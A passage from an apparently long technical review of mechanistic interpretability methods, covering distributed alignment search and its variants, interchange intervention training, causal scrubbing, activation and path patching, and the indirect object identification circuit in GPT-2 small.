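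The second rotation reached 0.97 to 0.98 in BERT, so the apparent relation was mostly a pair of stored words. In the equality networks, the same test for the identity of the first object stayed at chance, so as far as a linear subspace of that size can show, the network had replaced the objects with the fact that they were equal or unequal. The relation still accurately summarizes what BERT's later layers take from the subspace, but it would be wrong to conclude that layer 9 has already computed it. Anyone who reports a variable found by DAS should therefore also test whether it splits into the inputs the high-level model computes it from.

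More recent studies add other checks. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which applies DAS to addition and subtraction in text and images, uses separate examples for training, validation and testing. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports only how much a learned subspace outperforms the baselines, including a random subspace, and then tests whether it transfers to other kinds of input. Baselines are needed because DAS can raise IIA even in a large network with random weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that swapping a DAS subspace can change outputs more than swapping the whole vector, and argues that this larger effect alone does not show that the variable is better localised.

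### Changing the network instead of the alignment

DAS took its loss from interchange intervention training, an earlier method. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. DAS searches for each variable in a network whose weights are fixed, whereas interchange intervention training chooses in advance which neurons should hold each variable, then trains the weights until swapping those neurons has the predicted effects.

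Their smallest example is another network for logical AND, with h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂ and an output of h₁ + h₂ − 1. Its output is correct for all four inputs. But if we copy h₁ from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1), the output is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, or "false", although both high-level variables are now true. Over all pairs and both variables, the IIA is 81.25%. One training step on this pair raises the weights from x₁ to h₁ and from x₂ to h₂ by about 0.05 each, and slightly changes the output weights and the constant. The same swap now gives about 0.13, the IIA is 100%, and the network's output is still correct for all four ordinary inputs.

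In a deeper network, the swap joins two runs, so the weights before the swapped layer receive one correction from the base run and another from the source run. If the loss reaches zero on all pairs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. The model can also be a causal abstraction when the loss is above zero. In the AND network, for example, every swap gives the right answer after the training step, but the loss is still above zero because the probabilities have not reached 0 or 1.

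Geiger and colleagues used the method on three tasks. In one, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The network should read the top-right digit if the top-left one is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The high-level model describes only this rule, not how to recognise a digit. The other two tasks were following instructions in a grid world and MQNLI, the inference dataset on which the clique experiments had tested BERT. On all three, networks trained with the method generalised better and had higher IIA than networks given more training examples or trained on extra tasks.

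Because the researcher has put the algorithm into the network, the result doesn't show how an ordinary network solves the task. The method is therefore suitable for building a network with a known structure, but not for studying one that someone else has trained. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) partly avoid this limitation by training a second system to imitate a frozen classifier of images and text, so the training changes only the second system. This system generates an explanation in words and then predicts the classifier's label from it. During training, they swap a random 20% of the neurons in the classifier's final part and in its copy, and penalise differences between the two outputs.

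### Learning the size of the subspace

With DAS, the researcher must choose the layer, the position in the text and the size of the subspace. Trying every size for a vector of 1,024 numbers would take 1,024 training runs at each layer and position. Researchers usually try a few sizes and hope one works well. *Beyond the Readout*, for example, compares sizes 16, 22 and 32.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size a learned quantity. Their method, Boundless DAS, gives each variable a stretch of the rotated coordinates between two movable borders, u and v. Instead of copying a coordinate completely or not at all, it copies a fraction of it. For coordinate number i, the fraction is

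Mᵢ = σ((i − u)/β) × σ((v − i)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how blurred the borders are. Suppose that the borders are at 0 and 200. If β is 5, the swap takes 88% of coordinate 190 from the source, and 12% of coordinate 210. If β is 0.5, it takes practically all of the first and none of the second. Because the fractions change smoothly, gradient descent can move the borders while it learns the rotation. Training starts with a large β and shrinks it, and for the final evaluation Wu and colleagues round every fraction to 0 or 1, which turns the operation back into an ordinary DAS swap.

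This replaces many runs with one, but training the rotation still takes a lot of computation. For Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, the rotation matrix for a single vector had 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million entries. Wu and colleagues had to repeat the training at each position, in seven of the model's layers. Where the method found a variable, it ended up using 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

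The size that Boundless DAS learns may be larger than necessary. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) applied Boundless DAS and ordinary DAS to a task about names in a sentence. Boundless DAS used 15% of the dimensions for the position of a name and 47% for the name itself, while ordinary DAS used a fixed 20 dimensions. The two methods did about equally well on the position, so most of the extra dimensions there may have been unnecessary, but Boundless DAS did better on the name. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) used Boundless DAS to avoid a manual search over sizes.

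### Learning where to look

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, train a second neural network to choose the position. It receives a description of a variable, such as "the country of a city", and can read the target model's activations on both inputs. If the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", it might pair the last fragment of "Vienna" with "Paris". It also produces a vector v, which determines the subspace for this variable by reflecting a shared set of axes:

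R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv).

Here R′ is the shared set and I is the identity matrix. A reflection keeps the axes at right angles, so the result is a valid DAS subspace. Swapping the values in this subspace should make the target model continue "Vienna is in" with "France".

Sun and colleagues tested this on RAVEL, a benchmark in which a swap should change one attribute of a city, person or object and leave the others alone. The score averages the success rates on these two requirements. With Llama 3 8B as the target model, HyperDAS scored 84.7, against 76.0 for a version of DAS that was trained on both requirements but always intervened on the last token of the name. HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation to train as this version of DAS. It needed less memory when one network handled all 23 attributes (68 GB against 110 GB), but its average score fell to 80.7. Researchers still have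 to try several layers to choose one.

A second network with this much freedom can also learn to meet both requirements without separating the attributes. For instance, it could detect which attribute the base prompt asks about and intervene only if that is the one to be changed, so Sun and colleagues hid that part of the prompt from it. They also had to penalise it for pairing one source position with many base positions. Without the penalty, it spread a single source vector over most of the base sentence. When the penalty was too strong, it blended all the source vectors together, and this blend scored about 94% in training but failed entirely once each position had to be paired with only one other.

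Part of HyperDAS's advantage over the simpler method seems to come from finding good places to steer the model rather than from finding where the model stores the attribute. If a variable is stored at a certain place, a researcher should be able to both read it and overwrite it there. But for cities whose names had three fragments, HyperDAS usually read from the last fragment of the source name and wrote to the second-last fragment of the base name. When Sun and colleagues forced it to treat both inputs alike, its average score fell to 76.9, hardly better than the simpler method's 76.0, although it kept a clear lead on cities.

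### Matching effects instead of training rotations

Searching every layer with DAS is slow because each layer needs its own trained rotation. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first looks for parts of the network where a swap affects the output in a similar way to swapping a high-level variable. For each pair of base and source inputs, it records how swapping the variable changes the high-level model's output, and how swapping each candidate part changes the network's output probabilities. The changes over all pairs form the effect signature of that variable or part. On the equality task, with 1,000 base-source pairs and two possible answers, a signature has 2,000 numbers. If a neuron helps to encode whether the first pair in the task is equal, swapping it should shift the probabilities on the same examples, and in the same direction, as swapping the high-level variable for that pair.

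The matching uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the most efficient way to move material between places. The method gives each high-level variable the same amount of weight and distributes it over the candidate parts to minimize the total of weight times squared distance between the two signatures. The result is a table of how much weight goes from each variable to each part. In the basic form, every part must also receive its share, but Chang and colleagues relax this requirement for large models because it makes little sense when most parts are irrelevant. A second set of examples determines how many of the best-matched parts to swap and how strongly, and a third set provides the final score, all without gradients.

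On the equality task, PLOT scored 0.993 by swapping a few of the network's original neurons, while DAS scored 0.997 with learned rotations. PLOT took 3.9 seconds, and DAS, which tried every layer and every size up to 16, took 184. In one run, PLOT used six neurons for the first comparison and five for the second. So in these networks, each variable was spread over several neurons, but the variables mostly did not have to share neurons. Chang and colleagues trained their own networks on a fixed set of 100 objects, so their scores do not directly contradict the 0.60 and 0.73 in the original DAS experiment, but they make those baselines look too low to show that the task requires a rotation.

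Other networks do seem to need one. In a small recurrent network that adds four-bit numbers, PLOT scored 0.79 for the carried digits when it swapped neurons, and 0.94 when it swapped principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. DAS scored 0.99. For the multiple-choice task in the language model Gemma-2 2B, Chang and colleagues averaged the scores for the position of the right answer and for its letter:

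| Method | Average IIA | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| DAS in every layer | 0.896 | 510 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 0.875 | 25 |
| PLOT with principal components | 0.861 | 68 |
| A learned mask over principal components | 0.857 | 15 |
| PLOT with neurons | 0.833 | 49 |

PLOT is most useful here for deciding where to run DAS, since this cuts the time by a factor of 20 and loses only two percentage points. PLOT is less impressive by itself, because a simpler method, which learns which principal components to switch on or off, scored almost the same in less than a quarter of the time. PLOT with principal components did better than DAS on the letter of the answer (0.96 against 0.87) but much worse on its position (0.76 against 0.92).

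### Doing without a complete algorithm

All of these methods need a predicted output for every training pair, which normally comes from running the high-level model. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that IIA uses only these outputs from that model. They therefore ask the researcher only for a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

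Suppose a question about the colour of coconuts has four options labelled X, C, P and A. To find the variable for the position of the right option, the researcher lists the labels in that order and specifies that the base should take on the source's position. The percentages for each position come from the network's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 100% across the four labels. If the network gives C a probability of 0.70 and each other label 0.05, the second position gets 82% and each of the others about 6%. For each pair of questions, the source's percentages become the target for the base, and gradient descent searches for a subspace that produces them when swapped. If the network chooses the fourth option in the source question, its answer to the coconut question should become A after the swap.

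On the MIB benchmark, this method performed about as well as DAS when both had the same amount of data and training. It doesn't require the correct answers, so it can be used on questions the network gets wrong, which Mueller and colleagues had to leave out. On science questions, Muratore and Mathis found that it predicted the network's answers, including its mistakes, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did.

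How much work this saves depends on the task. To find the carried 1 in two-digit addition, the researcher has to list the sums with and without the carry, and so has to solve the problem anyway. Even when a short list of answers is enough, the method finds a subspace that controls which of them the network gives, but doesn't explain how the network computes the value stored there.

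## How does causal scrubbing test an explanation?

The tests described so far mostly change a value that should matter and check whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing instead changes at once everything that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right, and checks whether the network still performs its task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Researchers were judging each explanation with whatever checks seemed suitable, and Redwood wanted a single procedure that would work for almost any hypothesis.

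A precise hypothesis also determines which activations are interchangeable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a component that detects whether the input is even. Its activation on one even number should be interchangeable with its activation on any other even number. If a component plays no part in the hypothesis, its activations on all inputs should be interchangeable.

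### The parts of a hypothesis

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis consists of two graphs and a map between them. The graph G is the network, usually with its loss on the correct answers as the last step. The researcher may redraw G, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as it computes the same function. The interpretation graph I is the high-level model, and each of its nodes computes a feature of the input. The map c assigns each node of I to a node of G. If one node feeds another in I, the matching nodes in G must be connected in the same way.

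The map gives only locations. As with interchange interventions, the researcher does not have to know how an activation encodes a feature.

Redwood Research explains the method with inputs that contain three numbers, z₁ to z₃, and a label that is true or false. The network computes three activations, A, B and C, from the numbers and combines them into a fourth, D. According to the hypothesis, A represents whether z₁ is above 3, B whether z₂ is above 3, and D whether at least one of these two numbers is above 3, while C and z₃ don't matter. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should be able to replace its activation on the other.

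### How the algorithm picks its inputs

In the network itself, A, B and C all read the same input. To vary them separately, causal scrubbing treats the graph as a tree, with its own copy of the input for every path that leads to the output. It then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". The loss will use this label.
2. For D, draw an input that agrees with the reference on whether z₁ or z₂ is above 3. Suppose it is (1, 9, 2).
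3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) on whether z₁ is above 3, such as (2, 7, 5). For B, draw one that agrees with (1, 9, 2) on whether z₂ is above 3, such as (0, 8, 4).
4. For C, draw any input.
5. Since only z₁ should matter to A, keep the 2 and take A's other two numbers from a random input. Do the same for B, keeping only the 8.
6. Compute A, B and C from these mixtures, then D, and then the loss against the reference's label.

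The first number in the reference is above 3, but A runs on a 2. The hypothesis permits this because D should represent only whether at least one of the two numbers is large, and B now supplies the large one. Each step therefore has to agree only with the input drawn in the previous step, and the replacements accumulate across layers.

The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss. If the hypothesis is accurate, the average should be close to the network's ordinary loss. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer write-up of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the choice of inputs as the most random (maximum-entropy) choice that still gives each node of the tree-shaped high-level model the combinations of values it would receive in ordinary runs.

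By convention, all the unimportant inputs to a given node come from the same random example. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the researcher drew an attention layer as one node or as eight separate heads.

### Loss recovered

Chan and colleagues turn the average into a score:

Loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random) × 100%.

L_model is the network's ordinary loss and L_scrubbed is its loss after scrubbing. L_random is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs, so that they are unrelated to the right answers. For example, if the ordinary loss is 0.2, the shuffled loss is 2.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.7, the score is (0.7 − 2.2) / (0.2 − 2.2) = 0.75, or 75%.

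The score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so it is not a share of anything. A scrubbed loss of 0.1 would give 105%, and a loss of 2.4 would give −10%. Zero is also a very low baseline, because it corresponds to shuffling the network's outputs. A confident network then makes confident mistakes, so it does worse than a guesser who knows nothing and spreads its probability across the possible answers.

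### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. A balanced sequence has as many opening as closing parentheses and never closes a parenthesis before opening it. The network has three layers with two attention heads each. Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 (the numbers give the layer and the head, counting from zero) compare the two totals, and that head 2.1 checks the nesting depth at every position.

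This simple version recovered 88% of the loss, but the scrubbed network did much worse on balanced sequences than on unbalanced ones. The gap came from sequences like ")(()", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but start with a closing one. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 treat these sequences as unbalanced, but the hypothesis allowed the heads' activations on them to replace those from a balanced sequence. When the researchers added a check that the first parenthesis is open, the loss on balanced sequences fell from 1.31 to 0.65 and the score rose to 93%. They already suspected from plots of the heads' outputs that the network made this check. They would not have known to look for it from the 88% score alone, because sequences that pass one version of the test usually pass the other.

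They then added claims about how the heads get their information:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check, and where 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% |
| What the three heads check, and where 2.1 gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. The full version mixes up to 51 different inputs in a single run, and 42 of them feed head 2.1, one for each position in the sequence. Redwood concluded that the claims were reasonably but not completely accurate.

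Even the 72% score may overstate how good the explanation is. The scrubbed network's loss at that score was 1.22. A program that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of sequences that were balanced, would have a loss of about 0.57, which counts as 87% on the same scale. The scrubbed network still classified 82% of sequences correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so it had kept some real information. But it assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers, which greatly increases the loss.

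### Induction heads

The second case study, on induction, is a better example of how a low score can guide research. Induction is a way of predicting text from repetition. If "Dursley" appears early in a text and "Durs" later, a language model can look up what followed "Durs" the first time and predict "ley".

In the usual account, this takes two attention heads. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "ley" now records that "urs" came before. A head in the second layer, the induction head, uses that information to find "ley". An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from the position that matches. In the usual account, the induction head's query and value come directly from the tokens at their positions, and its key comes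 from the previous-token head.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied causal scrubbing to an attention-only language model with two layers of eight heads. It used only tokens after which induction often helps predict the next token. Running the induction heads on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers used this higher loss as the 0% baseline, rather than the loss with shuffled labels, so the percentages can't be compared with those for parentheses.

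| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens to query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule, scrubs the fourth again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
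| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The usual account recovered only 35%. Some of the researchers who had first described induction heads guessed roughly this figure when Redwood asked them. The query had the weakest of the separate scores. Part of the overall error arose because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token. This changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads use the changed representation. With this effect included, the value was nearly right, so the remaining errors had to be in the query and the key. Both depended on the last three tokens rather than on one.

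The researchers next examined the attention patterns of the first layer. Some heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, so at the word "Democratic" they attend to each previous "Democratic". Because all the copies carry the same information, such a head has the same effect as one that attends only to the current token. But its attention pattern varies greatly between texts, and swapping the pattern lowered the score considerably. When the researchers stopped scrubbing these heads, the score rose to 91%, but the hypothesis became vaguer. They preferred to treat three heads as if they attended only to the current token and to randomise whatever this left out, which gave 86%.

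The last refinement covers cases where the previous-token head does not attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The final hypothesis is much less simple than the two-head explanation, and it mostly describes which paths carry information, with little about what the model computes from it.

### Scrubbing and interchange interventions compared

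In the addition task, the interchange test on (1, 2, 3) changed only P, the neurons thought to hold the sum of the first two numbers. If another group, Q, is thought to hold the third number, a scrubbing test could take P from (3, 0, 8), where the first two numbers also add to 3, Q from (7, 7, 3), and every other activation in the layer from (9, 1, 5). The output should still be 6. If P had no effect on the output and the rest of the layer carried the sum, the sum would now come from (9, 1, 5) and the output would be 13.

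Causal scrubbing is good at exposing information that travels outside the proposed paths. Testing one path at a time can miss problems with an explanation. In the induction study, the three parts of the usual account scored 51%, 79% and 90% separately, but only 35% together. An interchange test can also replace several variables at once, but it typically replaces one and leaves the rest of the network intact, so the rest can compensate for whatever the hypothesis got wrong.

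Causal scrubbing never changes the answer that the high-level model would give. An explanation only has to keep the average loss low under scrubbing, whereas an interchange test requires it to predict a particular new output.

The 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues) discusses scrubbing as a kind of ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network. It expresses ablation as abstraction by a three-variable collider, a causal model in which two variables affect a third but not each other. Scrubbing can also be described in terms of interchange interventions, because every replacement copies activations from a run on another input. The hypothesis limits which inputs can serve as sources, and the tree allows the same activation to come from different sources on different paths. This makes the test stricter but slow, since the number of paths can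 grow exponentially with the size of the high-level model.

### Objections and replies

A hypothesis that every detail of the network matters will score 100%, because it permits no replacements. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents scrubbing as a test of whether a structure is sufficient to explain a behaviour, which seems right. Scrubbing doesn't test whether every part of the structure is necessary. Chan and colleagues say they prefer more specific hypotheses, other things being equal, but that scrubbing is meant only to work out what a hypothesis predicts. A score therefore means little unless we also know how much the researchers could randomise.

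*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on small hand-written computations, where the right explanation is known. One graph added four digits in a fixed order, and scrubbing gave sensible scores to hypotheses for the 24 possible orders. Swapping the first two digits did not raise the loss, and hypotheses that got more of the steps wrong had higher losses. But when a graph checked whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁, the hypothesis that it checks whether x₀ is greater than x₁ passed perfectly. For positive numbers, these are the same function computed in different ways. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, replied that scrubbing can tell algorithms apart if the hypothesis spells out their steps. For example, a hypothesis with separate nodes for the steps of quicksort would fail on a network that uses merge sort.

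The same study found a more serious problem. A hypothesis can pass even if it gets the network's outputs wrong, because scrubbing can improve some answers and spoil others while the average loss stays the same. In an invented example, the right answer is 9 or 11 for one kind of input and −1 or 1 for another, with each equally common within its kind. The network always outputs one of the two answers for the correct kind, but which one depends on an irrelevant detail of the input. Half its answers are exact and half are off by 2, so the mean squared error is 2. Under the false hypothesis that the output depends only on the kind, scrubbing swaps outputs between inputs of the same kind. Half the answers are still exact and half are off by 2, so the loss recovered is 100%, although about half of the individual outputs have changed.

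Chan and colleagues prefer comparing average loss to comparing outputs directly, because comparing outputs would force researchers to explain noise. Shlegeris adds that knowing the exact pattern of the noise would not help anyone predict whether the network's mechanism will work on new data. In the invented example, the hypothesis explains why the loss is as low as it is, since the irrelevant detail contributes nothing to accuracy, but it does not explain the network's outputs. Comparing average loss is therefore reasonable for explaining why a network performs well, but not for predicting its behaviour on particular inputs.

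Scrubbing can also inflate a network's score by breaking up harmful correlations. In the parentheses study, one hypothesis about head 2.1 scored 77%. A more detailed version allowed further replacements and should have scored no higher, but it scored 84%. This version took different parts of the head's input from different sequences, which diluted misleading signals that normally arrive together. The researchers did not accept the improvement as genuine.

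As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis in whatever way changes the score most. Shlegeris later described a similar test that looks for the most damaging set of permitted replacements instead of making as many as possible. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* suggests that a worst-case test would catch its main examples but might reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

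The dataset also limits what causal scrubbing can test. If two features always occur together in the dataset, scrubbing cannot show which of them a component detects. Swapped inputs must also match exactly on the feature being tested, so a researcher who thinks a neuron encodes a continuous quantity can't swap in an input on which the quantity is nearly the same. And if a hypothesis depends on a particular name at several exact positions in a text, the dataset may contain no second example to swap with.

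### Later use

A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote in a comment on *Causal Scrubbing* that he had been wrong to think he could interpret the scores. He thought a score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but that lower scores didn't show whether an explanation was mostly right or useless. In a later review, he called the negative results the work's main contribution and said they had led his team to give up interpretability research. He suspected that few others had adopted the method because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that people had used it a fair amount on very small models, and that an explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic had held up well.

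Researchers have adopted parts of causal scrubbing more widely than the full method. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, scrubbing helped make activations from other inputs a common alternative to average activations as replacements in ablation experiments.

The full test remains hard to pass, even for networks designed to be easy to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied transformers in which most weights are zero, and reported that its circuits were "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Meeting just one of the method's two requirements was much harder than passing a test that replaces activations with their averages. The researchers used the averaging test, and separately checked that the network failed when they removed the parts they considered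 relevant.

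## How are the relevant components traced when there is no hypothesis yet?

Interchange interventions, DAS and causal scrubbing all test an existing hypothesis. Without one, researchers work from the bottom up. They measure which components affect a behaviour, discard the rest, and try to work out what the remaining ones do. They call the remaining components and connections a circuit.

### Choosing a behaviour and a contrast

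Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that most studies of this kind follow the same steps. The researcher picks a behaviour, collects prompts that produce it, and chooses a score for how strongly the model shows it. They then decide how finely to divide the model, for example into single neurons, or into attention heads and MLPs (the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers). Finally, they change activations one after another and drop every component or connection that hardly affects the score.

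The most studied example is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the number a model gives to a possible next word before converting these numbers into probabilities.

Each normal ("clean") prompt also needs a corrupted partner, which looks similar but has a different answer or none. Researchers can corrupt the example by replacing its names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats. The choice of partner limits which components they can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts finds components that distinguish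 the two people, but not components that make the model name a country, because those do the same thing in both prompts.

### Removing and restoring components

Three common methods remove a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets its activations to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces them with activations from a corrupted prompt, as in an interchange intervention. Zero is an arbitrary value that the component may never produce, so later layers can fail for reasons unrelated to the task. The other two methods remove only what varies between prompts. For example, if a head always signals that the next word should be a name, mean ablation leaves that signal in place.

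The type of ablation therefore partly determines which circuit is correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives an example from a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information but resample ablation preserves it, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had tested search methods that use resample ablation but scored them against the circuit for zero ablation. When the later study scored them against the circuit for resample ablation, all of them recovered it perfectly.

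Researchers can also patch in either direction. They insert corrupted activations into a clean run to learn which components the behaviour needs, or clean activations into a corrupted run to learn which components are enough to restore it. The results can differ. If a later component needs signals from both A and B, corrupting A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either signal is enough, restoring A works, but corrupting A alone does nothing.

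Restoring components one at a time can also miss earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron recovers the answer, because its clean activation already includes the head's effect. Restoring only the head does not recover the answer, because the word "Peace" is still missing.

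To score a whole circuit, researchers usually corrupt everything outside it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, normalise the result as

Recovery = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where b is the full model's score on clean prompts, b′ is its score on corrupted prompts, and m is the circuit's score. If the logit difference is 4 on clean prompts, 1 on corrupted prompts and 3.4 for the circuit, the recovery is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8. Some studies simply divide m by b, which gives 0.85 here. By that measure, a circuit that recovered nothing would still score 0.25.

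Recovery can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Whether this is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two scores, each computed over circuits of many sizes. The area under the recovery curve is larger when the circuits perform the task well. The area between the curve and the line at 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the full model in either direction.

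### Patching a single connection

When researchers patch a head, the change reaches every later component. They cannot tell whether the head affected the output directly or through another head. Path patching changes only what one chosen receiver gets from one chosen sender:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Work out what the receiver's input would be if the sender had its corrupted activation and all other heads kept their clean ones.
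3. Run the clean prompt again with this input to the receiver, and let everything after the receiver run normally.

If the score drops, the connection matters. The receiver can also be the output itself, or just the query, key or value input of an attention head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Interpretability in the Wild*. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised it to any number of paths.

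### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small picks the right name. They made the prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since the model was small even in 2022, but researchers still test new methods on the circuit it found.

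Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Corrupting the direct path from a head to the output lowered the score sharply for only three heads, all in the last few layers. These heads attend mostly to "Mary", and the researchers suspected that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they took the model's early representation of a name, applied a head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into word scores. The name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

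The next question was why these "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Path patching into their queries led to four heads that attend from the last word to the second "John". Patching into the values of those four led to earlier heads that detect the repetition. In total, the circuit has 26 heads:

| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
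| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | 7 | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | At the last word, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Help to supply "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

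When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They guessed that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. The circuit leaves out most of what the MLPs compute. Disabling any one MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of these later MLPs together made the model unable to do the task.

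### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues checked the circuit in three ways. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated.

Faithfulness requires the circuit's score, F(C), to be close to the model's score, F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored within 0.1 of the model. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would therefore be the better explanation, even though it omits heads the model is known to use.

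**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are missing from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits, and either one is enough to do the task. A circuit that contains only the first is faithful. But if we remove the first from both, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works, so the circuit is incomplete.

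There are too many sets of heads to test them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, gave small differences for the full circuit and large ones for the smaller circuit. But a search for the worst case found sets that gave the full circuit a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so the full circuit fails the hardest version of the test. The search found similarly large differences for the smaller circuit.

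**Minimality** requires every head to be useful. For each head v, there must be some set K of other heads such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|.

The heads in K have to be removed first because a redundant head may seem useless until its substitutes are gone. Every head passed the test, but some changed the score by only about 1% of the model's logit difference, which is weak evidence that they matter.

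The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause.

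### What later work confirmed and revised

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested the groups of heads by swapping weights between heads. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The name movers were more interchangeable with one another than with heads from other groups. On a measure of group separation from −1 to 1, the original grouping scored 0.21 and random groupings averaged −0.28. This supports the grouping, although 0.21 suggests the boundaries are not sharp.

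The 87% figure has held up less well. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* measured the same circuit again with small changes to the method. Ablating connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, best matched the original hypothesis and gave a median well over 100%. Other choices gave scores below 0%. The score was consistently higher for one order of the two people's names than for the other, and it varied widely between prompts. The circuit behaves like the model on average, but on many single prompts it does not. The study argues that researchers using a different method might have found a different circuit and therefore a different algorithm.

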